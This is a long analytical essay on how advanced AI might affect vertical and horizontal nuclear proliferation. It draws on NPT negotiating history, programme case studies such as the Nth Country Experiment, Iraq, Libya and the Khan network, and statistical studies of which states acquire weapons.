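# Vertical and horizontal nuclear proliferation: how advanced AI could affect each

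## The two directions of proliferation and the AI tools involved

Nuclear proliferation, the increase of nuclear weapons in the world, can be vertical or horizontal. Vertical proliferation occurs when a state that already has nuclear weapons increases their number, quality or variety, as China does when it adds missiles to its nuclear force. Horizontal proliferation occurs when a state without nuclear weapons acquires them, as North Korea did, testing its first device in 2006.

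The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because states with and without nuclear arsenals need different things. A government with an arsenal already has fissile material, records of past tests and experienced laboratory staff, and it mostly wants to keep its warheads reliable or improve them. A government without one usually lacks the material, so a tool that saves the first government years of work may do very little for the second.

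### Where the terms come from

The terms "vertical" and "horizontal" proliferation grew out of the negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. In *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Goldschmidt, who chaired the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), credits the distinction to Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme. Bhabha used "vertical" for an increase in the arms of the five existing nuclear powers and "horizontal" for an increase in the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt does not date the suggestion, but Bhabha died in January 1966, so he must have made it no later than the first months of the talks.

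"Proliferation" was a new word in diplomacy. UN resolutions of the early 1960s, which began with an Irish proposal, referred to preventing the "wider dissemination" of nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt dates the first appearance of "non-proliferation" to 1965, which looks slightly too late, because Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, cites a letter of 10 October 1964, six days before China's first nuclear test, in which India asked the UN to put "Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons" on the General Assembly's agenda. The earliest firmly dated use of "vertical proliferation" in Kumar's study is in an internal note of 11 April 1968 by M. A. Husain, one of India's representatives at the Geneva talks. Husain listed the treaty's failure to stop vertical proliferation among the objections India had already made in public, so the phrase was probably familiar by then.

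The change of word mattered because dissemination needs a giver and a receiver, while multiplication can happen within a single arsenal. In the record of the UN General Assembly First Committee's *1445th Meeting* (1966), the delegate of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) credits India with this wider reading and prefers "non-dissemination" for the narrower problem of weapons passing from one state to another. Lord Chalfont, who spoke for Britain at the same meeting, objected that new interpretations of the treaty's aim could only "sow confusion and obstruct progress".

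V. C. Trivedi made India's case most fully in Geneva in 1967, before the committee of eighteen nations that drafted the treaty. In June, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he said the non-aligned countries wanted every state to make the same promise, and denied that they wanted compensation for giving up the bomb. Trivedi called a halt to weapons production "non-armament", as distinct from disarmament, because it destroys no existing weapons, and he saw no reason why it should bind only states without nuclear weapons.

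Trivedi's second argument, which he made at the September session, was that further proliferation "is only the consequence of past and present proliferation" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). British and French delegates had warned in the 1950s that more countries would build the bomb unless the existing powers stopped production, and Trivedi thought that the first British, French and Chinese tests, in 1952, 1960 and 1964, had confirmed this. The dates are weaker evidence than he suggested, because the British warning he cited in June came in 1956, four years after Britain's own first test, and the sequence alone doesn't show whether a halt in production would have kept France or China from building the bomb.

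India had company, up to a point. Eight non-aligned members of the committee had drafted five principles for the treaty, and the General Assembly adopted them in November 1965 by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. One principle called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a history by a member of the Egyptian delegation, shows how much disagreement that wording covered. The eight wanted "tangible steps" from the nuclear powers, for example:

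- a ban on all nuclear tests;
- an end to the production of fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) for weapons;
- a freeze and then a gradual reduction of stockpiles and delivery systems.

India and Sweden wanted such steps tied to the treaty, while others would have accepted later steps. Pakistan, like the United States, preferred to deal with the spread of weapons first and separately. But Guinea abstained, arguing in part that the nuclear powers merely wanted to legalise their monopoly.

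The narrow reading also had historical support. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) points out that the treaty's first backers, in the late 1950s, worried mainly about horizontal proliferation, fearing that the spread of weapons to more nations might set off nuclear wars.

### Articles I, II and VI

Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive or make them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The only countries that can ever meet this definition are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

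The non-nuclear states also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The nuclear powers are exempt, though Britain and the United States offered to open some of their civil plants to inspectors. Goldschmidt compares this offer to a traveller choosing which suitcase to show customs officers.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty addresses vertical proliferation only in Article VI, which commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date, and on disarmament. It doesn't limit any arsenal, set a deadline or require inspections. Goldschmidt, who was not a radical critic, wrote that the nuclear powers had divested the disarmament measures "entirely of their binding nature". India, explaining its refusal to sign, described an "imperfect obligation with no sanction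 behind it". The difference from Article II is practical as well as moral, because inspectors can look for a hidden enrichment plant, but no one can measure good faith in a negotiation.

The joint draft of August 1967 had no disarmament article. Trivedi said that a specific programme of disarmament would be ideal, but he conceded that the nuclear powers would not accept one and asked instead for an article affirming their "solemn resolve" to take meaningful measures. The final text of Article VI is fairly close to that request. India rejected the treaty anyway, and Kumar's documents suggest that its government had made up its mind well before the final draft reached the General Assembly. Husain privately doubted that the complaint about vertical proliferation was tenable, since most of the negotiating states saw the treaty as a measure against dissemination, but he advised keeping it up to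 "justify our decision not to sign NPT". The complaint described the treaty fairly, but it was also convenient for India, which wanted to keep its own nuclear option open with a nuclear-armed China next door.

Trivedi noticed a smaller gap in Article I, which forbids helping a *non-nuclear* state to make weapons but does not forbid helping another nuclear power to do so. He thought this might be a drafting error, but it stayed in, and Goldschmidt read it as leaving exchanges of technology among the nuclear powers unrestricted. So a nuclear-weapon state may share a warhead simulation with another nuclear-weapon state, but giving the same help to a non-nuclear state's bomb programme would be a breach.

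Diplomats still argue over how far the two halves of the treaty depend on each other. After the 2000 Review Conference (the parties meet about every five years to assess the treaty), the Carnegie Endowment (2000) concluded that support for "horizontal" goals relied on "vertical" reductions. US policy-makers at the time thought the pressure over their own arsenal was unfair and distracted from the "legitimate" problems of India, Pakistan, Iran and Iraq. Speeches at review conferences are weak evidence on the separate question of whether slow disarmament elsewhere has led any government to acquire nuclear weapons or to refuse them.

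### Cases that fit badly

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technical means to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Such a state has not proliferated in either direction, but it may be much closer to a bomb than it was a decade earlier. The treaty allows this. According to Goldschmidt, it prohibits nuclear explosions and permits everything else, including all stages of the fuel cycle, "even if they make it possible to produce nuclear ...". West Germany, Japan and Italy had insisted on that freedom as a condition of joining. West Germany signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium by centrifuge just as the treaty came into force, and none of its partners in the Western European Union objected.

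This is the most troublesome of the awkward cases for any study of AI. A technology could bring a dozen countries closer to a bomb without any of them building one, and the number of nuclear-armed states would not change.

The terms "vertical" and "horizontal" don't cover nuclear weapons that one state hosts for another. In the early 1960s Washington had proposed a multilateral NATO nuclear force, and Moscow feared that it would give West Germany some control over the use of nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt recounts that in late 1966 the United States gave up the force and the Soviet Union accepted the status quo, in which American weapons were stationed in allied countries and the allies consulted about their use. On the definitions here, a host state has not acquired nuclear weapons, because the owner keeps control of them. India objected to this as well. Trivedi complained in 1967 that the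 draft ignored both the stationing of weapons abroad and the training of other countries' soldiers to use them. He pointed to a 1966 UN resolution that aimed to prevent larger arsenals, the spread of weapons over the world, and an increase in the number of nuclear powers. Hosted weapons fall under the second of these aims.

North Korea's first bomb was horizontal proliferation, and everything it has added since is vertical. Bhabha's original wording tied "vertical" to the five members of the club, so the growing arsenals of North Korea, India and Pakistan would count as neither. The definition used here covers any state that has the weapon, whatever its standing under the treaty, and includes better weapons as well as more of them. Shaker's 1980 preface already pairs "vertically" and "horizontally" with "quantitatively" and "qualitatively". A computing technology would most naturally affect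 the qualitative part.

### The stages of a weapons programme

A nuclear weapons programme generally has four parts, which overlap in time. The first is research, which requires physics knowledge, trained people and computing. The state then needs fissile material, which is the hardest part to obtain and requires large industrial plant. Weaponisation turns that material into a usable, deliverable weapon. Delivery covers the missiles, aircraft or submarines that carry the weapon and the command arrangements that support them.

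Policy has long concentrated on the second part. Trivedi, who wanted a narrower system of controls than the treaty adopted, told the committee that uranium mines, fuel factories and reactors were no military danger in themselves. He said inspectors should watch the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He had a national interest in leaving reactors uninspected, but his reasoning helps explain why information alone does not make a nuclear power. Enrichment and separation happen in buildings that inspectors can visit, with equipment that suppliers can refuse to sell. Some of the skill is also tacit, meaning that people gain it by practice and can't fully write it down.

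The same four parts matter in a different order for a state that already has an arsenal. It has fissile material or knows how to make more, so its effort goes into maintaining and redesigning warheads and developing new delivery systems. Where nuclear testing has stopped, it relies on stockpile stewardship, which keeps warheads reliable through simulation and non-nuclear experiments. Much of that work already happens on computers, so AI can contribute to it more easily than to a first-time programme stuck at the enrichment stage.

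### The kinds of AI involved

Four kinds of system are relevant, and lumping them together as "AI" causes a good deal of confusion.

A predictive model learns patterns from past data and uses them to classify or estimate something new. It might flag an unusual building in a satellite image or an odd reading from a sensor at a nuclear plant. A surrogate model is more specialised. Researchers run a slow physics simulation many times and train a machine-learning model on the results. The trained model gives approximate answers much faster than the simulation, but the approximation may go wrong in conditions that the original runs did not cover.

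General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text and can explain, translate, calculate and write software on almost any subject. An agent is a language model with tools and a goal. It can search, run code, check the results and try again over many steps with little supervision. The usual measure of danger for both is uplift, the extra capability a user gains compared with other available help. A model that only repeats what is already in a library gives little uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

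The leading AI models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work as agents alone or in large teams. They have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They write most of the code at the companies that build them and do a growing share of the research there. Those companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, are some months behind. AI can therefore help with difficult technical work, but it is still unclear how much of a weapons programme consists of work that a computer can do.

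It is also far from clear how Article I of the treaty would apply to a private company that releases an open-weight model to the whole world. The article binds governments, and its drafters had in mind one state giving another a bomb or the know-how to make one.

Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes AI as a general-purpose technology whose military effects "run through organizations". On this view, a new capability changes little until militaries have built it into training, doctrine and routine, which they do slowly. This seems right for command systems and established arsenals, but it applies less to a small team of scientists using a chatbot, because they have no doctrine to change.

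### The treaties in 2026

The legal limits on vertical proliferation were always thin, and they weakened further in February 2026 when New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired without a successor. Perry World House blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about whether the US arsenal is large enough to also face China's build-up. Other nuclear powers are expanding or improving their forces. In March, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states. North Korea shows no interest in slowing its work on delivery systems.

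The NPT remains in force, with 191 parties, but its Review Conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed final document. The most recent ended in New York on 22 May 2026, after four weeks. The last conference to adopt a final document met in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three failures in a row had never happened before, and that this time the parties had come remarkably close to agreement.

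*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the breakdown to disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States. The US delegate said that his country had been ready to accept the fourth and final draft and that Iran had held the conference hostage. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country, and that the United States, Britain and France were themselves violating the treaty by refusing to disarm. The exchange continued the old argument over vertical and horizontal proliferation.

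The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the conference's first draft with its last and finds the largest changes in the section on disarmament. The last draft dropped criticism of the modernisation and expansion of arsenals, the call for a successor to New START, and the proposed moratoriums on producing fissile material. On horizontal proliferation, it also dropped the references to North Korea and cut long passages on Iran's safeguards violations to one bracketed paragraph.

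The NPT Review Conference made no progress on AI either. The first draft mentioned keeping human control over nuclear weapons, along with measures to reduce the risks from emerging technologies, such as interference with command and control. By the fourth draft, only a reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies remained, and the conference ended without adopting any text. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) states that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Adopting the fourth draft would have changed little. The dropped language concerned the command and use of existing weapons, and the remaining phrase would not have required anyone to examine whether AI helps a state build a bomb or improve one. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

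## Case histories of states that tried to build the bomb

AI can speed up horizontal proliferation only if it removes something that held weapons programmes back, and past programmes are the best guide to what that was. A programme that existed only on paper provided the most direct test of one possible barrier, a lack of published knowledge.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. The aim was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design, according to the declassified report quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. Analysts of the time used "Nth country" for whichever state might acquire the bomb next.

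According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington that collects declassified records, the physicists could read only open literature, though Livermore gave them unclassified computing and technical support. They dealt with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. The weapon had to be "militarily significant", and a few copies had to be enough to change a small country's foreign relations.

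Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took three, partly because the physicists worked part-time and the team changed, with Robert Selden joining in March 1965 and Pipkorn leaving in 1966. The design had its "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then gave classified briefings at government agencies in the style of a television news programme, and they learned whether the design would have worked only after the final briefing, at Livermore. According to Dobson, the veteran weapons designer James Frank told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

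So by 1967 a lack of published knowledge was no longer much of an obstacle to a crude first design. An AI model that searched and explained the literature might have saved the team a good part of its three years. But the team only designed a weapon, which was the cheapest part of the job. It didn't have to make plutonium, build the weapon, or pay for the necessary plants and hide them. According to an appendix to the report, those plants would have cost about $60 million in the money of the time, plus roughly $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, with plutonium production as the main expense.

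Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, with its library, and knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not. A real government might have been quicker, though. Two Livermore critics pointed out that the team chose a harder type of weapon partly because it was a more interesting scientific problem.

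Dobson and Selden, working from open literature, thought their design for a first bomb was credible without a test. But they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the far more powerful kind, without explosive testing, a limit that bears on vertical proliferation.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

The best-known account of what it takes to get from a design on paper to a working weapon is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). It draws on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons development. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who started again would have to repeat some of the inventing.

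*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definition, which covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The parenthesis matters for AI because someone may still write down knowledge that has only gone unrecorded, and a model can then learn it.

According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

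Dennis describes later cases in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal. The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied inside the Manhattan Project, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but had to reinvent much of the work after a 1946 American law cut off its access. The Livermore weapons laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to everything Los Alamos had on paper, but its first two tests failed. Dennis adds that American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level.

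Some of this evidence is weak. The Soviet Union spent its four years building an entire nuclear industry, so that figure doesn't isolate the time lost to missing skills. Livermore's designers deliberately tried something unlike the Los Alamos weapons, with unfamiliar materials, so their failures may show only that innovation is harder than copying. Pakistan is a better test. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, and he judges that this did little to speed up the programme.

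Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" because it makes early failures more likely and adds time and cost, but doesn't stop a determined state. He also points out that equipment can replace tacit skill. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

### Politicians and their scientists

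Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that nuclear weapons programmes became slower as knowledge and equipment spread around the world, which suggests that these were not the main constraints. Seven countries started dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three had succeeded by 2012, after an average of about 17 years, six had failed, and Iran's was unresolved.

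Hymans, a political scientist, finds the usual explanations for the slowdown in proliferation insufficient. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when Western governments began to enforce export controls seriously, and by then the slowdown was at least 20 years old. Air strikes have a mixed record, and by his account Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to turn vague intentions into a dedicated weapons project. Another explanation is that leaders lost interest, but Hymans thinks they did so because their programmes were going badly.

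His own explanation is how the programmes were managed. A weapons programme depends on large numbers of educated people cooperating and thinking for themselves, which they do better when their rulers leave them some professional autonomy. Even Stalin largely did so. Most of the later programmes belonged to states with weak institutions, whose leaders relied on greed and fear. In Iraq in 1987, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel asked the head of the enrichment centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. He thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and a costly part cracked on its first run. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

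One weakness of the argument, which Hymans partly concedes, is that nobody can measure the quality of state institutions precisely. Analysts may therefore be tempted to call a programme badly managed because it failed. The 17-year average also covers only three countries.

Events since 2012 don't settle whether Hymans was right about Iran. He wrote that it might take a very long time to build a bomb or might never manage it, and that attacking the country would probably unite its scientists behind its rulers. During the recent war with Iran, the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn judged in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* that the fighting had set the programme back but increased the country's desire for a weapon. The long delay fits Hymans's forecast, but sabotage, air strikes and Iran's own choices could each explain much of it.

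### Iraq and Libya compared

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, studied the failed Iraqi and Libyan programmes through archives and interviews. In her War on the Rocks summary, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she also blames weak institutions, but through a different mechanism. She argues that dictators who concentrate power in their own hands weaken the state so much that it can't plan, carry out and review a complicated technical project. Neither leader knew any nuclear science or had a clear picture of how the work was going, and for most of the time the scientists ran the programmes themselves.

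In Iraq, competing agencies blamed one another for delays. In 1985, the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed an agency that Kamel led, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the scientists.

Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s, and his nuclear weapons programme went very badly. Scientists often didn't come to work, and the regime could hardly fire them because it had so few. They spent the 1980s trying to produce centrifuges, without success. They left some of the equipment they bought unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would wreck it. Sand clogged the research reactor's pipes.

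Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how close Iraq came to a bomb and about Kamel's part in the effort. Hymans argues that Kamel wrecked a programme that had been progressing, and that by 1991 it had crumbled from within. The Carnegie Endowment's review of his book adds that Kamel abruptly switched enrichment methods and exposed the new effort by buying on the black market. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that the programme was beginning to make progress after its reorganisation, helped by those same foreign purchases, and that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Dennis, who stresses how slow Iraq's original enrichment method was, allows that Iraq might eventually have built a bomb, but never many. All of these judgements are counterfactual. The disagreement matters for assessing AI's effect on proliferation because better technical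 advice would have helped a programme a few years from success much more than one whose staff had given up.

Another, simpler explanation is that neither leader made the weapons programme his top priority, a problem no technical tool fixes. Braut-Hegghammer gave this lack of priority as her main reason in a talk, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP.

### The case that technology stopped mattering

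In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 of the countries succeeded with what Kemp called "a minimum of technical and human resources". If he is right, supply controls were never as strong as their supporters believed, and they have been getting weaker since the 1970s.

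Hymans's and Kemp's findings appear to conflict because Hymans counts bombs while Kemp counts centrifuges. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that most of the countries that could have built weapons stopped short, apparently content with the capability. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. They have nuclear latency, but they would not appear in Hymans's list of failures because they were not running dedicated weapons projects.

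Kemp also concedes much of the point about management. He says that a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme, and that the institutions of Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have held those countries back. He adds that technical barriers make such weaknesses worse.

If he is right that most states have been able to build centrifuges since the 1980s, AI has few technical barriers left to remove for them, and whether they build a bomb depends on their motives and alliances. AI would then matter most to the minority of badly organised states that still find the technology hard.

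### What the Khan network sold

The A. Q. Khan network is the closest historical parallel to a tool that helps weak programmes advance faster. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, stole centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco, used them in Pakistan's own programme, and later sold technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If documents and equipment were enough to build a bomb, his customers should have built one quickly.

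Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's network slowed down the programmes it supplied. The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, described a centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned, and didn't explain its designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its own simpler design for Khan's, which took six years to develop according to an estimate by Kemp that Montgomery cites. Simpler centrifuges developed domestically in other countries took an average of two. Iran and Libya inherited the same difficult design, and Montgomery cites Khan's own account that both lacked the industrial base, skilled workers and expertise to use it.

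Libya bought everything in Khan's catalogue. After Gaddafi gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its crates. A 2005 American government report, which Hymans quotes, concluded that Libya had bought the parts but could not "put them together and make them work".

The purchases also exposed the buyers. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory and had the ship carrying it intercepted. What they learned about the design Libya and Iran shared later helped sabotage Iran's enrichment plant.

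Montgomery is persuasive about Pakistan, which had a simpler alternative under way. The claim that the network slowed Libya's programme is harder to accept, because Libyan scientists had already spent a decade working on centrifuges without success. Iran built a large enrichment industry despite starting with a poor centrifuge.

North Korea chose a better centrifuge design than Iran or Libya had, and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges didn't bring that test forward. They have since added to its stockpile. Khan's network is notorious for horizontal proliferation, but in North Korea its clearest effect was on vertical proliferation.

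### Which barriers AI could lower

The histories suggest five kinds of barrier, and AI bears on them very unevenly.

| Barrier | Importance in past programmes | What AI could plausibly change |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | Small for a first design since the 1960s | Saves time for people who could already find it |
| Tacit skill | Slows programmes, rarely stops them | Some help in diagnosing failures; no substitute for practice |
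| Materials | The largest expense | Helps with engineering, but supplies no uranium, plants or equipment |
| Management | Ruined Libya's programme and hampered Iraq's | Might reduce the number of experts a state has to manage |
| Secrecy | Foreign purchases exposed several programmes | Could help either side |

Tacit skill is the hardest of these to judge. A language model learns mostly from what people have recorded, so it starts with explicit knowledge. But much of what an experienced engineer contributes is suggesting why a test failed, and a model can do some of that in conversation. It can't handle the material or feel that a machine is running badly. The most likely result is that people who already have a working laboratory would have fewer and shorter failures, which are roughly the source of the delay Dennis describes.

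AI agents could lower the management barrier only marginally, and in Libya they surely would not have overcome it. The failures Hymans describes came from large staffs of frightened or cynical people, and a programme that hands much of its calculation and software to agents needs fewer such people. But the Iraqi team would still have had to build and run physical machines under a boss who set 45-day deadlines. A ruler who punishes scientists for honest estimates is also unlikely to accept such estimates from AI.

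A state's ability to hide a weapons programme depends partly on the tools that inspectors and intelligence agencies have. Iraq concealed most of its programme from inspectors before 1991, so exposure was never certain even without AI.

### Does a general-purpose tool spread differently?

Montgomery extends his argument from centrifuges to AI, 3D printing and remote sensing. A new technology has to pass through four stages before it changes anything: users gain access to it, put it into regular use, rebuild their existing systems around it, and keep the advantage after other states have reacted. Khan's customers got through the first stage and mostly failed at the next two, while their purchases led to tighter export controls and better monitoring. Montgomery expects emerging technologies to meet the same resistance. Since AI can also help to find hidden facilities, he thinks the net effect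 is likely to be small in either direction. He sees vertical proliferation as the greater risk from 3D printing because the barriers to entry are high.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reply that Montgomery bases his argument on hardware. Centrifuges were specialised, complicated and useless for anything else, while general-purpose AI is a commercial product that people already use at work, so a state is likely to have skilled users before it considers a weapons programme. Their analogy is Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the country's military drone operations. Nobody needs to develop a nuclear model on purpose, either. Companies train their models to be good at all of mathematics, coding and science because that sells, and the models gain skills relevant to weapons as a result. Allison and Herzog also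 expect AI to automate some of the transfer of tacit knowledge.

The drone analogy fits only partly, because racing pilots already knew how to fly small drones, which was the skill the army needed. An office worker who is good with a chatbot has no comparable head start in enriching uranium. The analogy works better for a country with many practising engineers, but Kemp's history suggests that such a country already faced fewer obstacles.

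Allison and Herzog are more persuasive about how AI reaches its users. Khan's goods travelled by ship, and intelligence agencies could trace the parts. Millions of people download open-weight models for innocent reasons, so acquiring one gives no comparable warning. That removes one of the two mechanisms behind Montgomery's verdict on Khan's network, at least for the AI itself. A weapons programme would still have to obtain physical materials and equipment.

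AI leaves the other mechanism, poor absorption, mostly in place. Better advice won't much help a state that can't keep its electricity steady or get its scientists to come to work. Montgomery's scepticism therefore applies well to Libya, but much less to an industrial state with a functioning research system. AI might shorten the work for such a state, though the state would have had a fair chance of success anyway.

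### How far these histories can be trusted

Hymans's sample covers only 17 projects over some seventy years, and the successes differ from the failures in wealth, politics, alliances and date all at once. With so few cases, a scholar can nearly always find one that fits a favoured explanation.

Governments also keep the records secret. The US Department of Energy still withholds the main conclusions and the reading list of the Nth Country Experiment, so outsiders can't check how much the physicists relied on the open literature and how much on their surroundings. Accounts of China's gift to Pakistan come from the press. Even on Iraq, where inspectors and historians have had unusual access, two careful scholars disagree about whether the programme was collapsing or a few years from a bomb.

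None of the programmes in these histories had modern AI. The nearest comparisons are espionage, foreign advisers and black-market blueprints, which all gave states information they had trouble using. But a state can ask a current language model why its last attempt failed, which it could not do with a stolen document, though the answer may be wrong.

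## Statistical studies of which states acquire weapons

Case histories mostly cover states that tried to build a bomb. Political scientists have also compared those states with the much larger number that never started a weapons programme. They use data on nearly every country since 1945 to estimate which conditions were associated with seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons.

### How the studies work

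Each row of the data covers one country-year, so Brazil in 1975 is one row and Brazil in 1976 is the next. The row includes characteristics such as the country's income, its industrial capacity, whether it had a long-running military rivalry, and whether it had a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state. It also includes the country's nuclear weapons activity that year.

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) splits the path to a bomb into three stages, and much later work uses its dataset. A state explores nuclear weapons if it seriously considers building them but takes no major steps. It pursues them once it takes such steps, for example through a cabinet-level decision or work on technology that has no other use. In the usual coding, it acquires them when it first explodes a device or assembles a deliverable weapon. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of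 Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006), which accompanies their 2007 article, uses only two stages, a weapons production programme and possession, and treats the first as a precondition for the second.

Researchers usually use a hazard model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the chance that a country without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year, and how much each factor multiplies that chance. A hazard ratio of 2 means that the yearly chance doubles when other factors stay the same, so a chance of one in a thousand would rise only to two in a thousand. A country drops out of the model once it has the bomb, so researchers can't use these results to study vertical proliferation.

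Both pairs of researchers found that economic development, industrial capacity and a threatening security environment were associated with a higher risk of proliferation. Jo and Gartzke also measured latent capacity, using factors such as uranium deposits and the supply of nuclear scientists and chemical engineers, and found that states with more of it were more likely to proliferate. This measure is probably the closest to what AI might change, because a capable model could do some of a scientist's work, but it also includes uranium deposits, which a model could not supply.

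### Help from other states

A state can also get its expertise from abroad. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied "sensitive" assistance, which he defines as help designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant (reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel). Using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, he found that a state that had received such assistance was about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as a similar state that had not.

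The estimate comes from very few events. By Kroenig's count, nine states acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Nine other states received such assistance but had no bomb by 2000, though one of them, North Korea, has since built one. The result held when Kroenig removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time, but each test still included the other two.

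The variable is also binary, so Israel and Egypt receive the same score. France gave Israel a reactor, a reprocessing plant, a weapon design and training, while Egypt is on the list for French help with reprocessing. Yet Kroenig himself describes Egypt as a country that failed because it could not get substantial help.

Suppliers may also have picked the states that were most likely to succeed. Kroenig tried to correct for this by pairing country-years that had assistance with the most similar ones that did not, and the estimated effect grew to more than thirteenfold. He could match only on variables in the dataset, such as income, rivalries and alliances. The dataset did not measure how determined a government was, and a supplier that wanted its partner to have the bomb would presumably choose a determined one.

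For AI, Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance matters more than the size of his estimate. Such assistance often involved sending people. Kroenig notes that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully running, and he thinks recipients gained tacit knowledge this way. His variable leaves out scientific exchanges, which more closely resemble what a language model offers, so his estimate should not be taken as a forecast of AI's effect.

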